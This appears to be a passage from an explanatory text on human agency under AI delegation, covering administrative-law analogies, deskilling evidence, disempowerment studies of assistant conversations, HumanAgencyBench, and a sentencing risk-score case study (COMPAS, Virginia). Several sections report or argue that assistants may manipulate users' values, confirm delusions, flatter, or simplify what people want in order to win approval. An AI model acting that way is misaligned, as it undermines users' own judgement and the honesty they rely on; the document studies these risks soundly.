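Sometimes a reviewer cannot judge whether an AI system's answer is right, however much time she has, because she has far less expertise in the subject than the system. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that legislatures and courts already have this difficulty with expert government agencies. An agency that regulates chemicals understands them better than the politicians who created it or the judges who hear appeals against its decisions, and it may drift from its original purpose. American administrative law has rules for delegating power to such agencies, and Caputo suggests adapting them to decide when AI systems may help to govern AI.

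When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. For the housing software, "refuse claims from people whose savings exceed the legal limit, and do not count insurance payments" would be such a principle, while "refuse suspicious claims" would leave the software to decide what counts as suspicious. Congress must be especially explicit when it delegates a very important question. Caputo infers that people may need to keep some choices largely for themselves, such as how much risk from AI is acceptable or when armed forces may use autonomous systems.

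Courts also check an agency's procedure when they cannot judge its science. They ask whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, rather than a justification it made up afterwards. Before making a new rule, an agency must usually let the people the rule would affect comment, partly because they know things the agency does not. For example, tenants could have told the housing office that insurance payments look like income.

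The requirement to give true reasons is the hardest to apply to AI, because Posner's doubt about the reasons machine judges state applies here too. Caputo hopes that research on reading a model's internal workings will eventually give better assurance than a human agency can. He calls his analysis preliminary, and it concerns the governance of AI, so a housing office or court can use it to decide what to ask before delegating, but it doesn't prove that the answers will keep people safe.

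In one of his examples, an AI system would research and propose the level of risk at which a developer must run a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. That person would need enough time and independent advice to reject a proposal, and an employer who would not punish them for the delay.

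## Checking whether assistance weakens the people it assists

A planted-error test can show whether the housing officers catch the software's mistakes this year, but not whether they will still catch them after five years of mostly agreeing with it. Even accurate and welcome help can reduce human agency, which is people's capacity to form their own aims and act on them effectively.

### Four ways to lose agency

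Suppose Marta runs a bakery and asks an AI assistant about most of her decisions. Its advice is honest and usually right, and she is glad to have it.

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. Suppose someone lets an AI assistant forecast her cash flow each month. After two years she has forgotten how to do it herself, so she doesn't notice when a forecast leaves out a tax bill.

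Marta can still judge apprenticeship applicants, but she has stopped forming her own views of them. When two people apply, she asks the assistant before she has thought about either. Its answer sounds reasonable, and she accepts it.

Her aims can shift too. Marta opened the bakery to make slow-fermented bread. The assistant learns which suggestions she accepts, and she tends to accept the ones that sell. A few years later, bread bores her, and she wants a second shop and a range of iced doughnuts. She may have good reasons for the change, but the assistant helped produce the aim it now serves.

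Marta can also lose agency while her skills, views and aims stay the same, if they come to have less effect. The town council used to consult shopkeepers like her because it depended on the jobs and taxes they provided. If automated firms come to supply most of the revenue, the council can ignore her.

These losses need different remedies. Practice would restore Marta's forecasting, but it would not make the council listen. Automation bias can contribute to the first two, but all four can happen even if the machine's output is correct.

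### Why a person's approval is not enough

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI systems could leave people with less control over their lives even if the systems do what their users intend or would approve of. Many AI researchers regard meeting that standard as enough to make a system safe. The paper is mainly about future systems far more intelligent than people.

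They point out that childhood, culture and politics all shape what people want, and that an AI system they consult every day can too. Marta's approval is therefore not an independent check on her assistant, because the assistant has influenced the standard she judges it by.

Marta may not notice this influence. Psychologists distinguish feeling in control from being in control. On one leading account, the brain predicts what an action will do and produces the feeling of control when the result matches the prediction. Marta can tell from that match that she moved her own arm, but not where her wish to move it came from. A system could therefore change her goals while she still felt in control.

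The researchers then argue that seeking approval pushes systems in this direction. A system can win more approval by solving a person's problems or by making the person easier to please. Someone with a few simple wants is easier to predict and satisfy than someone with many complicated ones. The researchers therefore expect such systems to simplify what people want, even if the systems have no plan to gain power.

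They conclude that a system should evaluate its effect on agency separately from its user's approval. They define agency as the future availability of worthwhile goals that a person is able to achieve. If $f(g_i)$ is the value of goal $i$ to the person after the system acts, counting both how good the goal is and how achievable it is, they score the action as

$$K = \sum_i U_i\, f(g_i)$$

Here $U_i$ is 1 if the action leaves goal $i$ at least as valuable as before, and a penalty factor $\zeta_i$ otherwise. The penalty is meant to keep a large gain on one goal from justifying the complete loss of another. The system would add this score to the approval it expects and choose the action with the highest total.

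The formula does not quite work as intended. Suppose Marta has three possible futures (baking bread, teaching classes and catering weddings), each worth 10 to her, and the penalty factor is 0.5.

| Plan | Value of the three futures | Plain sum | Score with the penalty factor | Sum minus half of what she loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Favour one and shrink the others | 25, 4, 4 | 33 | 29 | 27 |
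| Favour one and abolish the others | 31, 0, 0 | 31 | 31 | 21 |

The penalty factor rules out the second plan but not the third, because it multiplies what remains of a goal, and under the third plan nothing remains. Subtracting a penalty for the amount lost, as in the last column, would fix this. Estimating the values at all is harder. Mitelut and colleagues accept that an exact calculation for everyone affected may be impossible, and suggest using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a first list of things to protect.

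They also ran simulations in which a person repeatedly chose among four options that paid the same on average. Random outside influences raised or lowered the value the person placed on each option, and over 10,000 choices the person kept using all four. They then added an AI system that recommended whichever option it estimated the person valued most. Each recommendation slightly raised the value the person placed on that option. This effect was only one two-hundredth as strong as the outside influences, but the person ended up choosing a single option.

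A rough calculation shows that such a weak nudge can matter if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose each outside influence randomly moves a value up or down by 1. After 10,000 of them, most of the movement cancels out, and the value is typically about 100 from where it started. A nudge of 0.005 is 200 times weaker, but 10,000 of them in the same direction move the value by 50, about half as far.

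The simulation shows that a small, steady push can narrow a person's choices if nothing opposes it. The researchers built that push into the model, so the simulation does not show that real assistants push this way. When they set a fixed limit on how far the system could change a value, the options remained, a result they call trivial.

### Delegating to do more of what one values

Marta might reply that she hands over the cash forecasts to spend more time at the oven. People have always delegated for this reason, and the skills they lose are often ones they can do without. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. It treats losing a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values, or act on those values.

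Having fewer options is not always a loss either. Someone who trains as a surgeon gives up most other careers, and parents give up many ways of spending their free time. A rule that penalised every lost option would classify most serious commitments as harmful.

But this reply takes Marta's values as given. If the assistant has helped to change them, she may truthfully say she delegates only what she doesn't care about, even though she used to care about it. The reply works well for cash forecasting, which she never enjoyed. It works less well for bread, which she has lost interest in, unless she can look back at what she once wanted and still prefer the change.

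In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each participant read about nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). The average rating was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 1.93 for creative work, and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support, where 31.8 per cent of answers were "none".

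As Marta's reply would predict, people wanted less automation if they worried that it would make life less exciting or fulfilling, but the association was small. With other factors held equal, people wanted 0.08 points less automation for each extra point of worry on a five-point scale, and 0.47 points more for each extra point of trust in the AI.

People who had used AI for a task wanted to hand over more of that task. They may have learned where AI helps, or using it may have changed what they wanted to keep doing themselves. Marta's reply fits the first explanation and Mitelut and colleagues' argument fits the second, but a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between the two.

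Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that people want AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming one. However, only 8.8 per cent of 2,156 written descriptions of how the AI should do a task mentioned human review, approval or control, while 48.0 per cent asked the AI to carry out the task itself. The question did not ask about approval, so more people might have wanted it if prompted. The tasks were also hypothetical, and 62 per cent of participants already viewed AI positively.

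### Doctors and students without the tool

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from a 2025 study of Polish doctors by Krzysztof Budzyń and others. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. After that, whether a doctor had the AI depended on the date of the examination.

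The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) in the three months before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the three months after. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning exposure to AI, so something else may have caused the fall. The total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

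The fall may also not reflect a loss of skill. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and a skill that well practised seems unlikely to disappear in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for a marker to appear on the screen, a habit that would probably be easier to reverse. The study does not show which explanation is right, or what happens to trainees who have never worked without AI.

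Even if a hospital responds by making sure the AI is always available, its doctors will still need to find the adenomas that the AI misses and recognise when it has marked a harmless fold. They will be less able to do this if their own detection gets worse.

A randomised experiment by Hamsa Bastani and others gives stronger evidence about learning. Nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but in a later exam without AI its users scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without it. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127 per cent, and its users did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI, which shows that the tool's design can prevent much of the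 harm. Because the students were still learning the material, the experiment is evidence about failing to acquire skills more than about losing them.

### Signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

An exam can show whether people have lost a skill, but it is harder to test whether they have stopped forming their own views or changed their aims. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of these changes in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, from between 12 and 19 December 2025.

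Under one definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, a woman might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead her about which species live there, press her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she otherwise wouldn't, or draft a public comment for her that does not express her view.

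Conversations rarely reveal what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these harms. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest on each measure as none, mild, moderate or severe. It rated a conversation severe if, for instance, the assistant confirmed a delusion or the user systematically handed over moral judgements.

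Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe types, occurring in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this type. The other two types each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

Rates varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, compared with about 5 per cent on health and less than 1 per cent on software. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages to send word for word, and the assistant told them how many hours to wait before replying.

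The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent they appeared to have acted against their values. Some users who sent messages drafted by the assistant later wrote "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because these figures don't include people who regretted a message but didn't tell the assistant.

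The figures are less precise than they look. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. The cases are also rare, occurring in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so even a low rate of false alarms could account for much of the total.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. But the people giving ratings may have changed. For example, if assistants made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people would rate a conversation to complain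 about one, and personal conversations would make up more of the sample.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They did so even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not when they seemed to have acted against their values, perhaps because they regretted it. This supports the claim that users' approval is a poor way to check whether an assistant preserves their agency. It doesn't prove that users prefer disempowering answers, because nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question. Flattering advice about quarrels raises the same problem.

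A further test bears on Mitelut and colleagues' concern that seeking approval pushes systems to weaken people. Developers often train assistants with a "preference model", a program that predicts which answer people would prefer. The researchers had one choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 made-up prompts that invited disempowering replies. Choosing this way did not make such replies much more common, which counts against the concern, but it did not make them much less common either.

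Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in low rates, and Anthropic's models did the rating. The other two had helped write an earlier paper warning that AI could disempower humanity, so they may have been inclined to look for harm. The four researchers published their instructions to the rating model, so other companies could repeat the study on their own assistants. However, outsiders cannot check the private conversations behind these figures.

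### Testing how assistants respond

Outsiders can more easily use invented questions to test how an assistant behaves. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) gave 3,000 such questions to 25 language models and scored the models on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries.

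A language model wrote the questions, and another marked each answer out of 10 by deducting points for listed faults. In one test, a statistics student asked for help working out why a measure of fit kept falling, but did not want a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment with random data, asked guiding questions, and scored 10. The older Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored 0.

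Support for agency was low to moderate overall, and more capable models did not consistently do better. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but the worst on avoiding value manipulation, a weakness that a company would miss if it looked only at the overall result. The tests for value manipulation involved unusual preferences, such as caring more about palindromes than about money, and a model lost marks if it steered the user back towards money.

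People also disagree about what the right behaviour is. An experienced user may want an immediate answer instead of a clarifying question, and a good friend might well mention the money. Sturgeon and colleagues accept this and warn against treating the results as a ranking. The benchmark also measures only what assistants write, so finding out whether people who use a high-scoring assistant keep more of their agency would take a trial that followed users over time.

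### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the problem of Marta's council to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, choose what to buy and go on strike, and partly because neither can run without human work. For example, someone can buy a coffee because many others grow, ship and pour it, mostly for wages they then spend.

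In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national output pays for labour. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and firms would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would similarly have less reason to represent its citizens.

This can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. A firm that keeps close human oversight may lose business to one that does not. Young people have less reason to train for work that machines may soon do, so fewer people will be able to do it. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues think people might remain wealthy while losing control of the economy, or might eventually be unable to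 afford land, energy and food. They argue that this could even lead to human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account treats technology as driving change and people as passive. Its feedback loops all make matters worse, and none provokes effective opposition. He argues that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, fear of AI could cause political conflict long before AI has replaced most workers, and that conflict could slow, divert or reverse the change.

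The criticism makes the outcome less certain but does not refute the mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and organise, and argued that losses in one area would weaken resistance in the others. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely but does not show that it would succeed. Success depends largely on timing, since a strike, for example, works only while the employer still needs the strikers.

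Oil-rich states are a partial comparison. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens' taxes, and many are autocratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can keep serving people they depend on less if strong protections are already in place.

An organisation that compares people and machines one task at a time will miss the gradual loss of people's influence, because each replacement removes only a little of it. A court that replaced jurors with software might get equally good verdicts, but it would no longer need ordinary citizens to agree before convicting anyone. Unlike a single court, a legislature can weigh that loss across all courts.

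### Four checks

The obvious way to protect against deskilling is to practise regularly without the tool. Marta could prepare every third forecast herself, and a hospital could have doctors examine some patients without AI. The practice should include the thinking as well as the routine. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and others, 16 airline pilots flew a simulator with the automation switched off. Their control of the aircraft had held up fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position or recognising a failed instrument. No trial appears to have established how much unaided practice would prevent a decline like the one in Poland. If AI finds more adenomas, doctors working without it will miss some that it would have helped them find, so it is better to practise on recorded or simulated cases.

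Periodic tests without the tool can show whether the practice is working if they include enough cases. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a hospital would need more than 800 unaided examinations both before and after the change. That is too many for a yearly check on one doctor. A set of recorded examinations with known adenomas would give an answer much sooner, because the tester could choose how many each recording contained. The staff should take the first test before the tool arrives, so that there is a record of how well they perform without it. The Polish study and the Turkish exam show that such tests can detect a loss, but not that testing prevents one.

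People can also record their own view before they see the machine's. Researchers have tested this more directly than the other checks. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and others, designs that made people think before relying on AI, including one that asked for their own decision first, reduced overreliance. The experiment did not test whether people kept their skills or aims over several years. Wheeler and colleagues note that such designs make a system less convenient to use. Answering first can also make people defensive, as the caseworkers in Douglas County may have been.

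Marta could use the same method for her aims. Each January she could write down what she wants from the bakery without asking the assistant, then read what she wrote in earlier years. If she finds that she has moved from bread to doughnuts, she can ask herself what changed her mind and whether she is glad of it. This takes little effort, but nobody appears to have tested whether it helps.

The last check is whether people could resume making the decision themselves. A formal right to switch off the software is not enough if nobody remembers how to do the work or the vendor holds all the records. An organisation needs its own copy of the data, staff who have practised the work, and someone with the authority to stop the system. It can test whether these are enough by running without the tool for a day. Legislatures could also make the legal authority for a machine's decisions expire every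 few years unless they vote to renew it. Neither the day without the tool nor the expiry date has been tested as a protection for human agency.

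## Working through a case: risk scores in criminal sentencing

Sentencing combines an uncertain forecast with a moral choice, and American courts have used machines to help with it for more than twenty years. The *Online Appendix* to Stevenson and Doleac's (2023) study of Virginia lists 27 states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, and six more where at least one county uses or permits it.

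Suppose a court in Virginia has convicted Daniel, who is 21, of stealing tools from a building site. He has one earlier conviction and no job. The state's sentencing guidelines recommend nine months in jail, but the judge may depart from them if she gives a written reason. She has to decide whether to jail him or put him on probation.

### What the sentence is for

Lawyers usually name four aims of a sentence. Retribution means punishing Daniel because he deserves it. Deterrence means discouraging him and others from stealing through the threat of punishment. Incapacitation means locking him up so that he cannot steal for a while. Rehabilitation means changing him, for instance through job training, so that he no longer wants or needs to steal.

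A risk score estimates how likely Daniel is to offend again. The score is directly relevant to incapacitation, because locking up a man who would not have offended prevents no crime. It is less useful for rehabilitation, since a high chance that he will steal again does not show whether job training would stop him. The score has no bearing on how much punishment he deserves or how many other thieves his sentence would discourage, so retribution and deterrence are omitted payoffs.

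How much the score should matter therefore depends on one's view of punishment. *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article on Virginia's use of the scores, contrasts two positions. Retributivists think the sentence should depend only on the offender's blame for past crimes. Utilitarians justify punishment mainly by the crimes it prevents. The criminologist Norval Morris combined the two in a theory he called "limiting retributivism", under which a court may consider risk but may not impose a harsher sentence than the offender deserves. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model laws, took a similar approach in 2017 when it recommended letting courts give lighter sentences to offenders who pose an unusually low risk.

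What counts as an error also depends on one's view of punishment. If Daniel goes to jail but would never have stolen again, a utilitarian who cares only about incapacitation will call that a false positive. A retributivist may answer that he deserved the nine months anyway. So a court cannot weigh the two errors until someone decides what the sentence is for.

### What COMPAS and Virginia's score contain

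Northpointe, now called Equivant, designed COMPAS in the late 1990s. The tool draws on more than 130 facts from official records and an interview with the offender. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists its five main areas as criminal involvement, relationships and lifestyle, personality and attitudes, family, and social exclusion, and notes that the company has a separate set of questions for women. COMPAS gives each person a score from 1 to 10 that compares them with a reference group, so a 10 means the person scored in the group's top tenth. In Wisconsin, the corrections department puts the scores in a report that the judge reads before sentencing.

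Virginia's score began as a way to save prison beds. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To make room, the legislature wanted courts to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from prison, and it told a new sentencing commission to find those who posed the least risk. The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to see which facts predicted a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. (A felony is a serious crime.)

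Courts across the state began using the resulting score sheet in July 2002. It covers people convicted of drug crimes, theft or fraud, if they have no violent conviction and the guidelines recommend jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for the offence, age, sex, employment, marriage and criminal record. If the total falls below a cutoff, they tick a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". For Daniel, this would mean probation or another sentence without jail. For someone facing a longer term in state prison, it could mean a shorter stay in a local jail.

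The judge can find Daniel's exact score by turning the pages, but the sheet gives no probability of reoffending, so she cannot compare his risk with a threshold based on the harm from each kind of error. The commission chose the score that would select the lowest-risk quarter of offenders. The cutoff therefore reflects how many people the state wanted to divert, and nobody had to say how many new thefts would be acceptable to keep one person out of jail.

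Prosecutors also use the sheet. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, many of them after negotiations in which both sides can see the score. The judge has formal authority over the sentence, but if she approves one that the lawyers have already agreed on, they have made much of the decision.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016, the American news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS by Julia Angwin and three colleagues. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

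Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labeled lower risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

Northpointe used the same data to reply that its scores meant about the same thing regardless of race. Among people labeled higher risk, a similar share of each racial group went on to reoffend, so a judge had no reason to read the label differently for a Black defendant.

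| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share with a higher-risk label among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share with a lower-risk label among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended among those with a higher-risk label | 63% | 59% |

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that a gap of this kind is unavoidable when two groups reoffend at different rates. Her proof is an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

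$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders who got that label. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders who got it. Northpointe defended its tool's PPV, while ProPublica objected to its FPR.

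The identity follows from counting. In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend, and the tool correctly labels $\text{TPR} \times pN$ of them. The ratio of wrong to correct positive labels is $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$, so multiplying the number of correct ones by this ratio gives the number of wrong ones. Dividing that by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people. Half of the first group reoffend, and 30 per cent of the second group do. The tool works equally well for both groups in the sense that, in each group, 60 per cent of the people it flags as high risk reoffend (its positive predictive value) and it flags 60 per cent of the people who reoffend (its true positive rate).

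| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 300 | 180 |
| Others with a high-risk label | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, but a harmless person in the first group is more than twice as likely to get it. The false positive rates could be equal only if the base rates were equal, the tool made no false positives, or the tool treated the groups less equally in one of the other respects. Labeling 160 more harmless people in the second group would equalize the rates but help nobody.

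Giving the decision back to people does not avoid the problem, because the identity applies to their predictions too. In Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's experiment, online workers who did not know a defendant's race had false positive rates of 37 per cent for Black defendants and 27 per cent for white ones. COMPAS had rates of 40 and 25 per cent for the same defendants.

Someone still has to decide which inequality matters more. If a legislature thinks a needless year in prison is equally bad for everyone, it should apply the same risk threshold to everyone and accept that the false positive rates will probably differ between groups. If it thinks such a year does more damage in a neighbourhood that has already lost many young men to prison, it has a reason to raise the threshold there. An openly race-based threshold would face a serious constitutional challenge in the United States, but the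 legislature could raise the threshold for everyone, which would spare harmless people in both groups.

The base rates are also open to doubt, because they count new charges rather than crimes. Suppose 60 per cent of each group in the table reoffend, but the police catch five in six of the reoffenders in the first group and only half in the second. The records would then show the 50 and 30 per cent above. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that choosing what to predict, and how to measure accuracy, is a value judgement. Once people have made those choices, the gap between what a tool such as COMPAS measures and what it is meant to predict is a question of fact. A court could investigate it, for example by checking whether the gap shrinks for crimes that victims usually report.

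### Eric Loomis's appeal

In 2013, police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

Loomis argued that the court's use of the score had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. Northpointe would not reveal how it weighted the answers, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also argued that a score drawn from other people's behaviour denied him an individualised sentence, and that the tool wrongly took account of his sex.

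The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016. It pointed out that he could check the facts that went into the score, since he had supplied some of them and the rest came from public records. It accepted the use of sex because men and women reoffend at different rates, so ignoring it would make the score less accurate. But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give other reasons that would support the sentence without the score.

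The court also required every report containing a COMPAS score to warn the judge that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk people, and that nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population. The report also had to say that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that its makers designed it for decisions after sentencing, such as treatment and parole.

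These limits are hard to apply. The court allowed judges to use the score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, but a judge who diverts one offender and not another because of their scores has used the scores to decide who goes to prison. An appeal court can check that the judge wrote down other reasons, but not whether she would have found them persuasive without the score. The warnings may not help much, since telling people to be careful does little to prevent automation bias.

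The court did not decide whether using Loomis's sex violated his right to equal treatment, because he did not claim that it did. It also did not decide whether unequal error rates between racial groups would make a score unlawful. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, relate computer scientists' definitions of fairness to the standards of scrutiny that judges apply. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. *Assessing Risk* predicts that defendants elsewhere will raise the due process question again.

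Virginia avoids the problem of secrecy by publishing its score sheet. Daniel's lawyer can add up the points herself and challenge any mistake. She can also see which facts count against him and argue about whether they should.

### What happened in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined what happened after Virginia introduced the score. They concluded that judges changed their sentences, but this produced no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

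To find out whether the ticked box affected sentences, the economists compared offenders just below the cutoff, who get the tick, with those just above it, who are much like them but don't. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) reported in an earlier version of the study that those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and that their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

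Even so, judges followed only 44 per cent of the recommendations for diversion. Diversion rates varied widely among judges. *Assessing Risk* reports that in the 2016 financial year, one judge diverted 7 per cent of low-risk offenders and another 85 per cent. Judges also diverted 23 per cent of the offenders who scored above the cutoff.

Some of this reflects the treatment available locally. Of 85 judges who answered a survey, 70 per cent rated their local treatment programmes less than adequate. In the areas with the fewest resources, low-risk offenders had a 44 per cent chance of a sentence without jail, compared with 71 per cent in the areas with the most. A judge who doubts that probation alone will keep an addict out of trouble may jail him even if she trusts the score. Other judges did not trust it, including one who said he paid very little attention to the worksheets and likened using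 them to visiting a psychic.

To measure the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders eligible for the score with ineligible ones, before and after its introduction. If sentences changed for both groups, something else was probably the cause. Incarceration did not fall among eligible offenders. Since people with a tick were treated more leniently, people without one must have been treated more harshly than before. Judges apparently took the missing tick as a bad sign, although the legislature had meant the score only to reduce sentences.

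Reoffending did not fall either. The 2019 version reported a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. The *Online Appendix* to the published version puts the rise at 0.8 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 1.8, so there may have been no change.

One reason is that the score was weak. Its AUC was 0.579, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give. The economists built their own model with many more facts and a modern machine-learning method, and it reached only 0.591. They suggest this is because the score covers only people convicted of minor nonviolent crimes, who are similar to one another. A group that mixed 70-year-olds leaving prison after decades with teenagers convicted of drug offences would be easier to rank by risk. A tool that distinguishes well among all offenders may therefore add little when a court is undecided.

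The commission revised the score about ten years later and removed employment and marriage. According to *Assessing Risk*, 12 per cent of drug offenders whom the new version rated low risk were reconvicted within three years, compared with 44 per cent of the rest, a much sharper distinction than the old score made. But Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that sentences, racial disparities or reoffending changed when courts adopted the new version. Better predictions make little difference if judges respond to the ticked box as they did before.

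Virginia's separate scheme for sex offenders let judges exceed the guidelines' usual maximum by 50, 100 or 300 per cent if an offender's score was high, and it never recommended leniency. Yet after its introduction, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24 per cent. The economists suspect that a low score partly protected judges from public anger over a light sentence, a worry several judges had described to them. Kentucky's bail recommendations seem to have protected judges from blame in a similar way. The data cannot confirm this explanation, but they show that lawmakers cannot assume a score will move sentences in the direction they intend.

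Judges elsewhere have ignored a score altogether. Pennsylvania introduced one in 2020 to help judges identify candidates for alternative sentences. The 23 judges and other officials interviewed there for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) called the tool "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing", according to the author's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Some did not know that their courts were supposed to be using it. Interviews cannot show how often a tool changes decisions, but it cannot influence judges who have never heard of it.

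### When youth counts both ways

Virginia's judges departed from the score most consistently when the offender was young. Under the 2002 score sheet, Daniel gets 13 points for being under 30, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison would have added only nine. Young people reoffend more often, so the points make the prediction more accurate.

But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Young people tend to be impulsive and immature, so many judges think they are less to blame. The same impulsiveness that makes Daniel more likely to steal again also makes him less to blame for stealing. His age is therefore a reason for a longer sentence if the aim is incapacitation, but a shorter one if the aim is retribution.

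The *Online Appendix* finds that, among people with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge, those under 23 received sentences about 23 per cent shorter than older offenders did. The 2019 version estimates that the score still raised young people's chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation.

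A researcher who sees only whom a judge jailed and whom she released can mistake this kind of leniency for bad forecasting. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research, including the New York bail study, may have overestimated judges' errors for this reason. Their argument is stronger for sentencing than for bail in New York, where judges were not supposed to consider what a defendant deserved.

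Chouldechova's identity applies to age as well as race. Young people reoffend at a higher rate than older people. As a result, among people who would not reoffend, a tool whose labels are equally reliable for both groups will usually label a larger share of the young as high-risk, and Daniel may be one of them.

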